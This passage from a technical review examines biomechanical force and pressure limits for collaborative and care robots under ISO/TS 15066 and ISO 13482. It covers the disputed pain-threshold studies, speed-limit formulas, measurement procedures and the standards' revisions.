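3. Extend the trend of the outer cells into the corners, which the film could not cover.
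4. Add up the pressures to get a total force, and compare it with the force that the machine had recorded.
5. Scale all the pressures so that the two totals match, and take the highest.

The corners are a likely source of error. The Mainz researchers extended lines drawn through the outer cells, and since pressure usually rises towards a corner, the estimate could end up far above any actual reading. The Magdeburg researchers at first drew a straight line between the cells on either side of the gap, which can never rise above the higher of the two. Scaling could make the error worse, because the last step multiplied every pressure by a large number if the film had registered only a small part of the force. For their analysis of repeatability, the Mainz researchers left out presses in which the film had registered less than 5 per cent of the force, which would mean a multiplier of more than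 20.

This doesn't prove that the Mainz pressures are wrong. The Mainz group tested the plunger on materials of different hardness before designing the procedure, and it described its aim as preliminary estimates of peak pressure. The Magdeburg team also scaled its pressures to the recorded force. It began a computer simulation of what happens in the corners but ran out of money before finishing, and it admits that its own corner estimates may be wrong.

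Behrens and Pliske nevertheless wrote that they do not believe the Mainz limits represent people's "actual pain thresholds", and they strongly recommended their own values for future standards. Besides the control group, they cited the 18 of 28 tested points where their impact pressures were lower than the Mainz clamping pressures. That would mean a quick blow hurts more than a slow squeeze, but earlier research and the force readings from both laboratories suggest the opposite.

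Eleven people is a very small sample to compare with a hundred. For the forehead, the 95 per cent confidence interval of the Magdeburg limit runs from 57 to 252 newtons per square centimetre, so wide that few other estimates would fall outside it. But chance alone does not explain the lower limits at soft parts of the body. At the abdomen, the interval runs from 37 to 81, while ISO's limit is 140. ISO's limit is above the top of the interval at 20 of 24 body points. The size of the Mainz study doesn't help much here either, because more volunteers reduce random error but don't correct a flaw in how a laboratory calculates pressure.

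The Korean results mostly support Magdeburg, though less clearly than the Magdeburg team suggests. At the 90th percentile and for men only, the values from Park and colleagues were on average about 20 per cent higher than those of the control group, though some were lower. At the 75th percentile, they often fall between the values from the two German laboratories, and at the abdomen they are closer to Mainz's. Park's volunteers also waited for a stronger pain, which should have raised their thresholds. The second Korean study asked for a milder pain and found lower pressures than Park's.

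The Mainz group does not seem to have replied to the criticism. The journal article by Geissler and colleagues on the meaning of peak pressures came out before it. The Magdeburg team also found that the article's 80th percentiles are identical to the 90th percentiles in the group's 2014 report, so one of the labels must be wrong.

The Mainz pressures are probably too high for soft parts of the body. The force readings are similar, so the volunteers in the two cities evidently felt pain at about the same point, and the difference in pressure comes from the step from force to peak pressure. If the lower pressures are right, ISO's limits permit a good deal of pain. At the palm, the thigh and the crook of the elbow, ISO's pressure limit is higher than every threshold in both the Magdeburg control group and Park's study.

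A robot's test result also depends on how peak pressure is estimated. If a company checks its robot with a film and its method gives lower readings than the Mainz procedure did, the robot will pass at some loads that the Mainz procedure would have put above the limit.

### How much pain to allow

A better film could settle the dispute over pressure, but a committee would still have to choose a percentile. The formula can show that 80 newtons on the breastbone hurts most people and 24 newtons hurts few. Whether a more productive robot justifies hurting more people depends on what employers may ask of workers. Muttray and colleagues recognised this when they gave their percentiles to the standards committee.

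The choice of reference group is also a judgement. Under the Magdeburg formula, the 75th percentile for the breastbone is 51 newtons in a group of women and 97 in a group of men. The researchers assumed 70 per cent men to resemble a factory, and they note that the real share of women in European manufacturing is below 30 per cent. A limit that follows the make-up of the workforce rises as the share of women falls, so the few women who work there get less protection. A committee could just as well take the 75th percentile for women, or for whichever group is most sensitive at each body point.

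There is a fair case for accepting slight, brief pain if contact is rare. But the Magdeburg tests, which injured nobody, stopped at each volunteer's own pain threshold. A limit at the 75th percentile is above most people's thresholds, so the tests don't show that it would prevent injury. Behrens and Elkmann also warn that examining the skin by eye can miss injuries, and that magnetic resonance imaging is more reliable. Their slides also list, without explanation, a finding that pain thresholds exceed injury thresholds. This contradicts the same laboratory's report elsewhere that injury thresholds are three times as high as pain thresholds, and it may be a mistake.

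Pain also depends on more than the load. DGUV describes the pain threshold as partly psychological, and the Magdeburg researchers concede that emotions can shift it, which makes them doubt how objective any such limit can be. A tired or frightened worker may feel pain at a much lower load than a calm volunteer who controls the machine. DGUV's guide advises that workplace instructions for a robot cover possible contact in light of the operator's state of health. The standard gives no number for how much less force a more sensitive person should face, so an employer who follows this advice has to decide.

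## From force limit to robot speed, and the test of the finished machine

ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for converting a permitted force into a permitted speed, and the installer then checks the result with a measuring device. The formula's predictions can differ greatly from the measurements, especially for hands.

### Two masses and a spring

The formula treats a collision as two blocks with a spring between them. One block is the robot, which has the mass m_R and arrives at speed v. The other is the body part, which has the mass m_H and is at rest. The spring stands for the flesh, and its stiffness k is the force it takes to compress it by one unit of length. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit step by step:

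1. The spring slows the robot and pushes the body part away until both move at the same speed. At that moment the compression is greatest and the force peaks.
2. The total momentum stays the same throughout, so the shared speed is m_R·v / (m_R + m_H).
3. The two blocks now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact. The difference, which has gone into the spring, is ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H. Physicists call μ the reduced mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses.
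4. A spring that pushes back with a force F stores an energy of F²/(2k).
5. Setting the two energies equal gives F = v√(μk). If F is the limit for that body part, the highest permitted speed is v = F/√(μk).

ISO/TS 15066 sets m_R at half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the mass of the load. A robot with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a two-kilogram load therefore counts as 12 kilograms. For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reprints the specification's values: a clamping limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 40 kilograms. In a free impact the force limit doubles to 280 newtons, and the calculation goes as follows:

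- 1/μ = 1/12 + 1/40, so μ is 9.23 kilograms.
- √(μk) = √(9.23 × 25,000) = 480, with k in newtons per metre.
- v = 280/480 = 0.58 metres per second.

At that speed the chest compresses by about 11 millimetres and absorbs 1.6 joules, the energy of a 160-gram apple that has fallen one metre.

The same robot gets very different speeds with other limits and other body parts:

| Contact | Force limit (N) | Body mass (kg) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Highest speed (m/s) |
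|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free impact, ISO | 280 | 40 | 25 | 0.58 |
| Breastbone, free impact, Magdeburg proposal | 110 | 40 | 25 | 0.23 |
| Hand, free impact, ISO | 280 | 0.6 | 75 | 1.35 |
| Back of the hand, free impact, Magdeburg proposal | 250 | 0.6 | 75 | 1.21 |
| Hand, clamped, ISO | 140 | no recoil | 75 | 0.15 |

The dispute over the force limits therefore matters much more for the chest, where the Magdeburg researchers' value would slow the robot by 60 per cent, than for the hand. A speed of 0.23 metres per second is just under the 2025 standard's limit of 0.25 for a robot's reduced-speed function, according to IBF Solutions.

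In the last row, the hand cannot move away, so it acts as if it were infinitely heavy, and μ equals the robot's full 12 kilograms. The robot may then move at only about a ninth of the speed it could use near a free hand. A free hand weighs so little that the robot knocks it aside before much force builds up.

Zanella and colleagues calculated the resulting speed limit for a robot that has no sensors to detect people's positions. The limit has to allow for the worst contact, a face trapped against something. For a small arm made by Franka Emika, it is about 0.10 metres per second. They estimate that the robot could go more than ten times as fast if it were certain that it could only touch, say, someone's arm or torso, and that nothing would trap them.

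### What the formula assumes

The derivation works only if all of the following hold:

- The body part can move away, and has the mass that the specification gives it.
- The person is standing still. If not, v has to be the speed at which the two approach each other.
- Flesh behaves like a metal spring, equally stiff at any depth and at any speed.
- The robot is a single lump with the same mass in every pose.
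- The motors neither push nor brake during the impact.
- Everything happens along one straight line.

The second assumption is easy to break. If a worker leans towards the robot at 0.3 metres per second just as it arrives at 0.58, the formula gives a chest force of 424 newtons instead of 280.

ISO's own derivation also assumes that the two bodies do not bounce apart. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) gives this as one reason the speed limit is "severely conservative". But Zanella and colleagues point out that the limit doesn't need this assumption. The force peaks before any bounce, so a bounce cannot change the peak.

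The same work's other reason, the robot's mass, has more to it. A door is harder to push near the hinge than near the handle, and a robot arm likewise seems heavier or lighter depending on its pose and the direction of the blow. Engineers can calculate the mass that a person would feel:

m = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here u is the direction of the blow, M is a matrix of the arm's inertia, and J is a matrix that converts joint movements into movements of the point that strikes. J and M both change with the pose. For the Franka arm, ISO's rule gives a mass of 5.5 kilograms, while this formula gave 2.9 in one test position. Zanella and colleagues found that, averaged over many poses, ISO's rule cuts the permitted speed to 57 per cent of what the pose-dependent mass would allow near the chest, and to 90 per cent near the hand. In some poses, ISO's rule permits too high a speed. *A General Safety Framework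 for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that the final draft of the new standard still used half the robot's mass.

The masses assigned to body parts are also rough. A man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but ISO/TS 15066 uses 2, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. For the thigh it uses 75 kilograms, the weight of a whole person, on the grounds that someone standing on a leg cannot pull it away.

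Nobody had checked the stiffness values in experiments before Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, went back to the Magdeburg pendulum tests. The old values came from the same literature survey as the force limits. The pendulum had recorded how far the flesh gave way as well as the force, so the two researchers could plot one against the other. Flesh turned out to be soft at first and then stiffer, with a roughly straight line after the first few millimetres. The slopes of that line often differ from ISO's values. Since speed depends on 1/√k, the effect on the formula is easy to work out:

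| Body point | ISO stiffness (N/mm) | Measured stiffness (N/mm) | Speed with the measured value, relative to ISO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 150 | 233 | 0.8 |
| Breastbone | 25 | 26 | 1.0 |
| Abdomen | 10 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Back of the hand | 75 | 48 | 1.25 |
| Thigh | 50 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Shin | 60 | 144 | 0.65 |

So for a given force limit, the formula lets the robot hit a shin too fast and makes it move unnecessarily slowly near a thigh. The measured values also have weaknesses, because they come from the small hard plunger, with the curves scaled up to the higher forces of the blunt foam disc, and some body parts slipped in their straps. Behrens and Zimmermann warn that combining new force limits with the old stiffness values would give wrong results, which "could ultimately pose a serious health risk".

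### The test of the finished machine

ISO/TS 15066 lists limits and a formula, but no method for measuring what a real robot does. Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, had already built a prototype device for the purpose, which Falco, Marvel and Norcross (2012) describe in *Collaborative Robotics*. It copied the stiffness of different body regions and recorded the force of a collision. The procedure in DGUV's guide uses the same idea:

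1. The installer works out which contacts are foreseeable. Workers reach into the robot's space by reflex, lean over to watch, clear faults and catch falling parts. Clamping should happen only to hands and arms, if the installer cannot rule it out altogether. A well-planned workplace may leave only a few contacts to measure.
2. The installer switches off any limit on force or speed that is not a safety function, or assumes the worst case, because a setting that might fail cannot count as protection.
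3. The measuring device goes where the body part would be, fixed in place. It contains a spring with the body part's stiffness under a layer of padding, and a film measures the pressure. For the abdomen, for example, the spring yields by a millimetre for every 10 newtons, and the padding is soft and 21 millimetres thick.
4. The robot clamps or strikes the device, which takes at least 1,000 readings a second. A filter removes vibrations faster than 100 cycles a second.
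5. In a clamp, the installer compares the lasting force and pressure with the clamping limits, and any short peak at the start with the higher limits for free impacts. In a bump, only the peak counts.
6. If the force is too high, the installer lowers the robot's force and speed settings. If the pressure is still too high after that, the hardware has to change, for instance to a larger contact surface, padding or an elastic gripper.

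The installer must give the customer the limits for each expected contact. DGUV also calls for a yearly inspection and a check of the loads after wear, repairs or a crash.

In the United States, the Robotic Industries Association's *Testing Methods for Power & Force Limited Collaborative Applications* (2018) is a technical report on the same subject, which offers guidance and is not a standard. It includes requirements for the measuring device and its calibration, the number of tests, and when to repeat them. The method excludes forces from the person's own movement, such as a worker leaning into the robot.

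In 2021, after a proposal from Denmark, ISO began work on a more detailed method of its own, ISO/PAS 5672. *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications* (Vincent and Dossogne, 2021) describes it as an expansion of the test annex in the draft of the new robot standard, based on newer research. It was to cover mobile platforms and powered grippers as well as arms, and publication was planned for April 2023. A publicly available specification (PAS) lasts at most six years, after which ISO has to turn it into a standard or withdraw it.

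DGUV found that changing the spring in the measuring device altered the measured force only slightly, and accepts a single spring of 75 newtons per millimetre if the robot cannot reach the head or neck. IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), a spreadsheet with a guide from DGUV's research institute, recommends at least two devices, one hard and one soft, because a robot's control system may react differently to each. IFA's advice seems safer, and following it takes only one more set of measurements.

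Real flesh is soft at first, but pressure films crease on a soft pad and record false peaks. Behrens and Zimmermann needed a fairly hard pad, seven millimetres thick, to keep the film flat. The device is therefore stiffer than flesh at the start of a contact and absorbs less energy, which errs on the side of a slower robot. The pad also makes the device as a whole less stiff than its spring. In their tests, a spring of 75 newtons per millimetre under such a pad behaved like one of 47.5.

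DGUV wants the measuring device fixed even when testing a free bump, so that the results are repeatable. A fixed device cannot recoil, so it acts like a body part of infinite mass. This lowers the permitted speed of the 12-kilogram robot only from 0.58 to 0.51 metres per second for the chest, but from 1.35 to 0.30 for the hand. If the robot moved at the formula's speed for a free hand, the same formula predicts that it would strike the fixed device with nearly 1,300 newtons and fail the test by a wide margin. Some researchers choose a mass in between. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) replaces the hand's 0.6 kilograms with 5.3, the mass of the measuring device, which would allow the same robot 0.53 metres per second.

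### One collision, several readings

Most collaborative robots stop or back away when they detect contact. If one hits a hand lying on a table, the hand is trapped but the force lasts only a moment. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) showed that the specification ISO/TS 15066 does not settle how to treat this case. It first distinguishes clamping from free (transient) impact by whether the body part can move. Fourteen pages later, it adds that clamping lasts for an extended time and a free impact is short. A short blow to a trapped hand fits neither definition fully. A white paper from the testing company TÜV Austria counts any contact as transient if it lasts at most half a second and the person can then withdraw.

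Kirschner and colleagues found several ways to handle the case and calculated the speeds for four commercial robots. For the UR10e, an arm made by Universal Robots, the formula gave 1.25 metres per second with a free hand's mass and 0.28 metres per second with a hand that could not move. The specification can also support an approach without a formula, in which the installer measures the force and compares it with the clamping limit or with the higher limit for short impacts.

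The researchers then let the robots strike a measuring device. They did not try the speeds of 1.25 and above on the stand-in for a hand, because they expected forces beyond the 500 newtons that the device could take. At the slower speeds, all the readings should have been below the limit of 280 newtons:

| Robot | Speed (m/s) | Force close to the robot's base (N) | Force farther out (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
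| Universal Robots UR10e | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
| Franka Emika | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
| Techman TM5 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |

The two test points were only 10 to 20 centimetres apart, yet the force differed by 61 to 135 newtons. A better estimate of the robot's mass, which depended on its pose, didn't help. With that estimate, the formula allowed the Franka arm to move at 0.55 metres per second, and the arm hit with up to 413 newtons. For a blow to the back, where the limit is 420 newtons, the formula mostly overestimated the force, often by more than 100 newtons, and would have slowed the robots unnecessarily.

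A likely explanation is that a robot's motors keep working during the impact. The force then depends on how quickly the robot detects the contact and how far it travels before it stops, and the formula includes neither. The Magdeburg researchers may have been able to rely on a similar formula because their pendulum has no motors and its mass stays the same. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* calls that formula a considerable simplification that still estimates peak force well.

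DGUV's procedure gives a workable answer to the question of definitions by splitting the record of a single contact in two and comparing the opening peak with the higher limit and the lasting force with the lower one. An installer elsewhere who interprets the definitions differently could still arrive at a different speed for the same machine. Kirschner and colleagues would drop "transient" and "quasi-static" as names for the situation and have standards state separately whether the person can move and how long the force lasts.

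Measuring is more reliable than calculating, but it takes time. Kirschner and colleagues took about half an hour to set up one test position and needed around six attempts to find the highest permitted speed, so one position took 52 minutes. Testing three contact points on two body parts would take more than five hours, not counting pressure measurements. Changing the robot's task requires new tests, so they doubt that frequent changes would be economical, although cheap task changes are one of the main attractions of these robots. They suggest that researchers measure each robot model once, at many speeds and positions, and publish the forces as a map. An installer could then start from a nearly correct speed. In 2017 DGUV hoped that robot makers would supply simulation tools good enough to replace measurements, but none existed yet.

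IFA notes that many applications also exceed the limits unnecessarily because installers have set the safety parameters wrongly. This finding concerns force and pressure readings, so accident records would be needed to tell how often contact above the limit injures a worker.

### Edges and sharp tools

The speeds above come from force limits, but at an edge or corner the pressure limit is stricter. On the back of a clamped hand, an edge that touches half a square centimetre may press with 190 × 0.5 = 95 newtons instead of 140, if the pressure is even. This lowers the permitted speed of the 12-kilogram robot from 0.15 to 0.10 metres per second, and halving the contact area would halve that speed. According to DGUV, the clamping pressure at the edges of tools and workpieces determines the design in most applications.

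This calculation doesn't apply to blades and points, because the pain studies used a plunger with rounded edges and a cut is a different injury from a squeeze. ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contact and requires installers to avoid sharp contact in every case. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* cites earlier work that classed shapes with a contact area of half a square centimetre as sharp. DGUV considers large, heavy or angular workpieces unsuitable for this way of working, and advises programmers to turn edges away from the worker while the arm is moving. If a sharp object still poses a risk to the head or neck, DGUV calls for a guard, which may be transparent.

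### The limits in the 2025 standard

Zanella and colleagues report that the new edition of ISO 10218-2 took the methods and limits for both kinds of contact unchanged from ISO/TS 15066 into Annex M, so engineers can use either document. Even the force limits, which were meant to be preliminary, stayed the same. The Magdeburg group had published its proposed limits three years before the new edition.

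The text around the numbers did change. ISO's chapter on verification requirements now has a subsection on biomechanical limits, and Annex N, which is informative like Annex M, gives guidance on validating applications that use power and force limiting. According to IBF Solutions, the companion standard for the robot itself introduces a class of very weak robots that pose no significant hazard and whose control systems face lighter requirements.

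The spreadsheet from IFA, the German insurers' institute, uses the Magdeburg data. In its worked example, an installer tests a robot that might hit a worker's hands or arms, and lowers the speed until every reading is within the limits. The limit for the hand is 250 newtons, close to ISO's 280. For the arm it is 150 newtons, half the ISO limit for a free impact on the upper arm. A robot that strikes an arm with 200 newtons therefore passes under the ISO standard but fails under the spreadsheet.

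## Care robots under ISO 13482

ISO's table of limits protects working adults whom a robot touches by accident. A robot that helps an 85-year-old out of an armchair has to touch her, and must keep touching her until she is steady on her feet. Makers of such machines work under a separate standard, ISO 13482, published as ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). ISO defines a personal care robot as one that contributes directly to people's quality of life, outside medicine. The standard concentrates on three types:

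- A mobile servant robot travels around a building to fetch objects or give information, much like a butler or a receptionist.
- A physical assistant robot adds to a person's own strength. Some kinds, such as exoskeletons, strap onto the body. Others, such as powered walking aids, leave the user free to let go.
- A person carrier robot takes people where they want to go, normally at low speed in pedestrian areas.

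The standard excludes toys, flying robots, industrial robots and medical devices, though the line around medical devices is hard to draw. In guidelines on applying the standard, ISO (2019) classes an exoskeleton as medical if it makes up for a disability, but as a physical assistant if a health worker wears it to lift a patient. A robot that moves patients between bed and wheelchair is also medical. The category depends on the intended purpose, which the maker states. Two nearly identical standing aids could therefore fall under different rules if one company sells its machine to patients and the other to older people who are not patients.

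### A procedure instead of a table

ISO 13482 is a type C standard, which means it covers a particular kind of machine. It takes precedence over more general safety standards where they differ, but its method comes from one of them, ISO 12100. The manufacturer goes through a list of hazards, estimates the risk from each, and reduces the risks that are too high.

The standard sorts hazards into 15 groups. The hazards include battery charging, navigation errors, the robot's shape, its noise, wrong decisions by its software, and people failing to notice it. According to *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications*, some entries apply to exoskeletons only in part or not at all. ISO acknowledges that the list is incomplete, so makers have to look for further hazards in their own designs.

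For estimating a risk, the 2019 guidelines offer an example with four questions:

1. Would the injury be slight or serious?
2. Is a person exposed to the hazard rarely or often?
3. How likely is the dangerous event?
4. Could the person notice it in time and get out of the way?

The answers lead to a number from 1 to 6. The maker decides the highest acceptable number and normally justifies the choice. ISO explains acceptable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

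If the maker relies on a control system to reduce a risk, for instance by limiting force, that function needs a performance level. Performance levels are defined in the machine safety standard ISO 13849-1 and measure reliability from a (lowest) to e (highest). At level d, the chance of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. The more severe and likely the harm, the higher the level the function needs. ISO 13482 recommends levels for typical robots, but the maker chooses the level based on its own risk assessment and should document substantial reasons for choosing a lower one.

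A performance level is a numerical requirement only for how reliably a safety function works. A force limiter at level d will very reliably enforce the limit its maker chose, even if that limit is too high.

### A robot that helps a person stand up

People stand up and sit down more than 50 times a day, according to *Active robotic assistance for standing and sitting*, an experimental study of the path that a robot's handle should follow. Rising from a chair puts more load on the knees and hips than walking or climbing stairs. The paper cites a study in which 22 per cent of a group of healthy older adults could not get up unaided from a seat at about knee height.

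Suppose a company develops a machine with a powered handle that such people hold while they get up. Under ISO 13482, the work would go roughly like this:

1. **Category.** The users are not patients and can let go of the handle, so the machine is a physical assistant robot that does not strap to the body.
2. **Limits of use.** The company describes who will use the machine and where. ISO's worked example is a 150-kilogram robot that fetches and carries things for elderly people at home. Its makers restrict it to slopes below five degrees and forbid it to handle knives or very hot objects. For the standing aid, the company might set a maximum body weight and require that the user can grip with both hands.
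3. **Hazards.** The handle could rise too fast, trap a finger, start before the user is ready, or stop when she is halfway up. The whole machine could tip over. ISO requires makers to give particular attention to differences in users' physical condition, knowledge and experience.
4. **Risk.** A fall can cause serious injury, the user is exposed to it many times a day, and she cannot step aside. In ISO's example scheme, these answers push the risk towards the top of the scale.
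5. **Reduction.** The company has to begin with the design itself, for instance a slow handle and a wide base. Only then may it turn to safeguards such as force control, and finally to warnings in the manual. ISO's reason for the order is that safeguards can fail and people may not follow instructions.
6. **Performance levels.** Each safety function in the control system gets one. ISO divides each type of robot into high-risk and low-risk kinds as a first guide. The fetch-and-carry robot counts as high-risk because it is neither small nor light.
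7. **Verification.** ISO lists eight ways to check the result, including inspection, practical tests, measurement and examination of the software. The manual has to describe the risks that remain.

An emergency stop, the usual safety response in a factory, could hurt the user here by leaving her half standing without support. The guidelines address this in general terms, noting that a stop isn't the only way to reach a safe state and that a care robot may slow down or steer around people instead. *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots*, a leaflet from Britain's standards body, BSI, makes a similar point. It says a person carrier should make sure its passenger is properly seated before it moves, and should stop only where the passenger can safely get off.

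### Who supplies the numbers

At the fifth step, the company needs a number for the maximum force the handle may exert. ISO 13482 defines a "safety-related force limit" as the most force that a point on the robot can exert without creating an unacceptable risk, but it gives no number and has no counterpart to the factory table. ISO explains in the opening section that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts existed when it published the standard.

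A manufacturer may borrow values from elsewhere if it validates that they are appropriate. ISO mentions research on the pain tolerance of adults, and ISO/TS 15066, which was published two years later. ISO also promised fuller data for children, elderly people and pregnant women in a later edition. Until then, each manufacturer had to choose the dose and the permitted level, which the factory standard sets for all manufacturers.

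For intended contact, the 2019 guidelines add the target that forces should be low enough for the user to feel no "pain or discomfort". This is stricter than the factory table, which allows a pressure that hurt most of the Mainz volunteers. But people begin to feel discomfort at different forces, and the guidelines do not specify how many users a maker should protect from it.

ISO (2020) supplied the tests in a technical report, ISO/TR 23482-1. They include the following:

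- For mobile robots, one test measures injury parameters in a collision, and another examines force control in both intended and unintended contact.
- For robots that strap to the body, an annex covers measurements on a piece of artificial skin and the damage that a tester can observe on it.
- For all personal care robots, there are tests of noise, surface temperature and electrical safety.
- Other tests check stability on slopes and steps, whether a mobile robot stops in front of obstacles, and how well a robot identifies objects.

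The maker chooses the tests and their settings, and may substitute other tests. The contact tests have headings for mobile robots and strapped-on robots, so a standing aid bolted to the floor fits neither. ISO also warned that few people had tried the methods. There were too few suitable laboratories worldwide for a round robin, in which several laboratories test the same product and compare results. The dispute between Mainz and Magdeburg over peak pressure shows why such comparisons matter.

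The electrical test takes better account of who uses the robot. A tester pushes a standard artificial finger into every opening to see whether it reaches a live part, and uses a thinner one if children may be around. Contact force could also have separate limits for different users if the data were available.

### Why the factory limits do not carry over

Borrowing from ISO/TS 15066 would be the obvious shortcut, but the specification suits a different kind of contact and different people.

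The factory limits concern accidental contact, which may last a fraction of a second or, in the Mainz tests, several seconds while the force grows steadily. A care robot may support someone for minutes. The limits can be too strict for this longer contact. The table allows 220 newtons on a clamped thigh, but a chair pushes up on a 70-kilogram person with well over 400 newtons without hurting them. The limits can also be too lenient, since light pressure that lasts for hours can cause pressure sores in someone who is bedridden. Limits for long contact have to take its duration into account, but the factory table distinguishes only between a brief blow and a clamp.

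The pain studies applied force straight into the skin, but a robot that washes, dresses or lifts a person also rubs and drags the skin. The measuring method in ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) leaves out friction and shearing. The document is for professional use and does not apply to consumer or medical robots, although ISO says its methods may be useful for them.

A strict force limit makes a factory robot work more slowly. But a standing aid that gives way at its force limit may drop its user, so too little force is also a hazard.

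*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* points out that industrial rules normally assume trained users who can supervise the robot, and that frail older people and their carers lack this training. The review also calls industrial standards unsuitable for assistive robots because they do not address direct physical contact. That is too sweeping, since ISO/TS 15066 is almost entirely about such contact, though mostly when it is accidental.

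**Health and age.** The Mainz study excluded people with diabetes and other conditions common in old age, and had no volunteers over 66. Park and colleagues tested nobody over 50 and excluded men with chronic illnesses, pacemakers or artificial joints. Only three of their 90 volunteers were underweight. Heavier men had pain thresholds 32 per cent higher than the rest at the shoulder joint and 27 per cent higher at the neck muscle, but 15 per cent lower at the back of the hand. Thin people may therefore feel pain sooner at the shoulder, where a robot might well hold them.

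In the same study, men over 30 had higher pain thresholds than men in their twenties. But the older group was only 38 on average, and a higher threshold would not necessarily make an old person safer. The argument for pain limits is that pain comes before injury. If pain comes later with age while skin and blood vessels become more fragile, an old person might bruise before feeling pain. The 65-year-old woman in Mainz who bruised after a press of 19 newtons is only one case, but care robots are meant for people like her.

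Without better data, some developers apply a safety margin. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) sets robots seven tasks, such as touching or scrubbing the forearm, upper arm and abdomen of a care recipient lying on a nursing bed. It reduces the Magdeburg group's clamping limits from 100 to 35 newtons for the arm and from 60 to 21 newtons for the abdomen.

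Both cuts leave 35 per cent of the original value. If pain thresholds vary as much on the arm as on the breastbone, a limit of 35 newtons is at about the 8th percentile under the Magdeburg formula, so about one healthy volunteer in twelve would still feel pain. That is far more protective than a limit at the 75th percentile. But the formula describes the healthy people in the Magdeburg tests, and the margin for a frail person remains a guess.

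A more careful approach ties each safety claim to the people it covers. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends stating the intended users, the task, the surroundings, the kinds of contact the robot may make, and any training or protective equipment the claim assumes. This would at least show when a factory limit had been applied in a nursing home.

### The revision

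ISO put a draft of the second edition of ISO 13482 to a vote between August and November 2024. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots, both personal and professional. It adds clauses on cyber security and on robots that use lifts, and treats wearable robots in much more detail. It drops the clauses on person carriers and sets no requirements for transporting people.

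The draft's list of main changes does not mention contact limits. The draft has clauses on collisions and on physical contact during interaction, but none of its annexes is a table of limits, and ISO does not list ISO/TS 15066 among the documents indispensable for applying it. The introduction no longer mentions the prospect of data for children, elderly people and pregnant women. The opening section no longer includes the warning that no recognised pain or injury data exist, although a footnote still warns that figures in one of the older standards may not suit elderly people and children.

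Two definitions show how the draft avoids numerical limits. A "hazardous force" is one that creates an unacceptable risk, which is the old definition turned around. A "low-power wearable robot" is one that its user can overpower. The second definition sets a kind of limit that depends on the wearer, since an exoskeleton that a young man can easily resist may be too strong for his grandmother. A manufacturer would still need to know how strong the weakest user is.

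The draft is firmer about reliability. The 2014 edition recommended performance levels, which, according to ISO's guidelines, were no substitute for the maker's own assessment. In the draft, the performance requirements for safety functions fill a normative annex of about 17 pages. Committees evidently find it easier to agree on acceptable failure rates for safety functions than on force limits for a robot's contact with older people.

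ISO registered the final draft of the revised ISO 13482 in July 2025 and still listed it as in the approval phase in June 2026. No new edition seems to have been published since, so the 2014 text remains current. Annexes relate the draft to the EU's Machinery Directive and the new Machinery Regulation. The committee is also working on ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a common standard for service and industrial robots, which was at the working draft stage in April 2026. According to its scope, people of any age or ability may use service robots, while industrial robots belong in workplaces where public access is barred or restricted.

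### Stress, confusion and misuse

ISO 13482 treats stress as a hazard like any other. The 2014 edition has a clause on hazards from "stress, posture and usage", and the 2024 draft has a separate heading for mental stress. Under the standard's method, a maker should therefore first look for a design that causes less stress, then for safeguards, and only then write a warning.

ISO 13482 deals with confusion in several places, including clauses on people who are unaware of the robot and on the design of its controls. The 2020 test report covers whether a robot responds correctly when it receives commands from several remote controls, or from the wrong one. ISO tells makers to consider differences in users' knowledge, experience and physical condition, but does not mention memory or judgement. Someone with dementia might ask the standing aid to lift her and then forget why the handle is moving.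 A careful maker would consider this anyway, because the risk assessment has to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Under the 2019 guidelines, the maker first changes the design to make such misuse less likely. Any misuse that remains possible then helps determine the robot's intended uses and limitations, so the standing aid's manual might exclude people with dementia. This affects who is blamed, because ISO holds the maker fully responsible for what a robot does autonomously and does not blame a user who was using it as intended. A family that gives the standing aid to a grandmother with dementia may have stepped outside the intended use without knowing it. ISO puts instructions last among protective measures because people may not follow them, and this concern is especially strong in her case.

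ISO's test report specifies a noise test with a sound level meter, a distance of one metre and pass criteria. It has no test for stress, although researchers have measured how people react to robots moving near them.

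## Discomfort, annoyance and stress that standards already limit

Annoyance at traffic noise is a feeling, like stress beside a robot, and it has a recommended limit in decibels. The *Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region* (2018), from the World Health Organization's European office, recommend keeping road traffic noise outside people's homes below 53 decibels, the level at which about one resident in ten is highly annoyed. The limit is non-binding advice to governments, and it applies to places, not products. The experts who set it had to do much the same work as the makers of the robot table, though they used a questionnaire instead of a plunger.

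### From a survey answer to 53 decibels

ISO's *Acoustics — Assessment of noise annoyance by means of social and socio-acoustic surveys* (2021) specifies how to word the survey question about noise annoyance. Interviewers ask people how much noise from a given source has bothered, disturbed or annoyed them at home over the last 12 months or so. One version of the question offers the answers "not at all", "slightly", "moderately", "very" and "extremely", and the other asks for a number from 0 to 10. The question should come early, before other questions have drawn attention to noise, and interviewers must not paraphrase it. They should say "noise from aircraft" rather than "noise from the aircraft", because "the" would suggest that there is aircraft noise.

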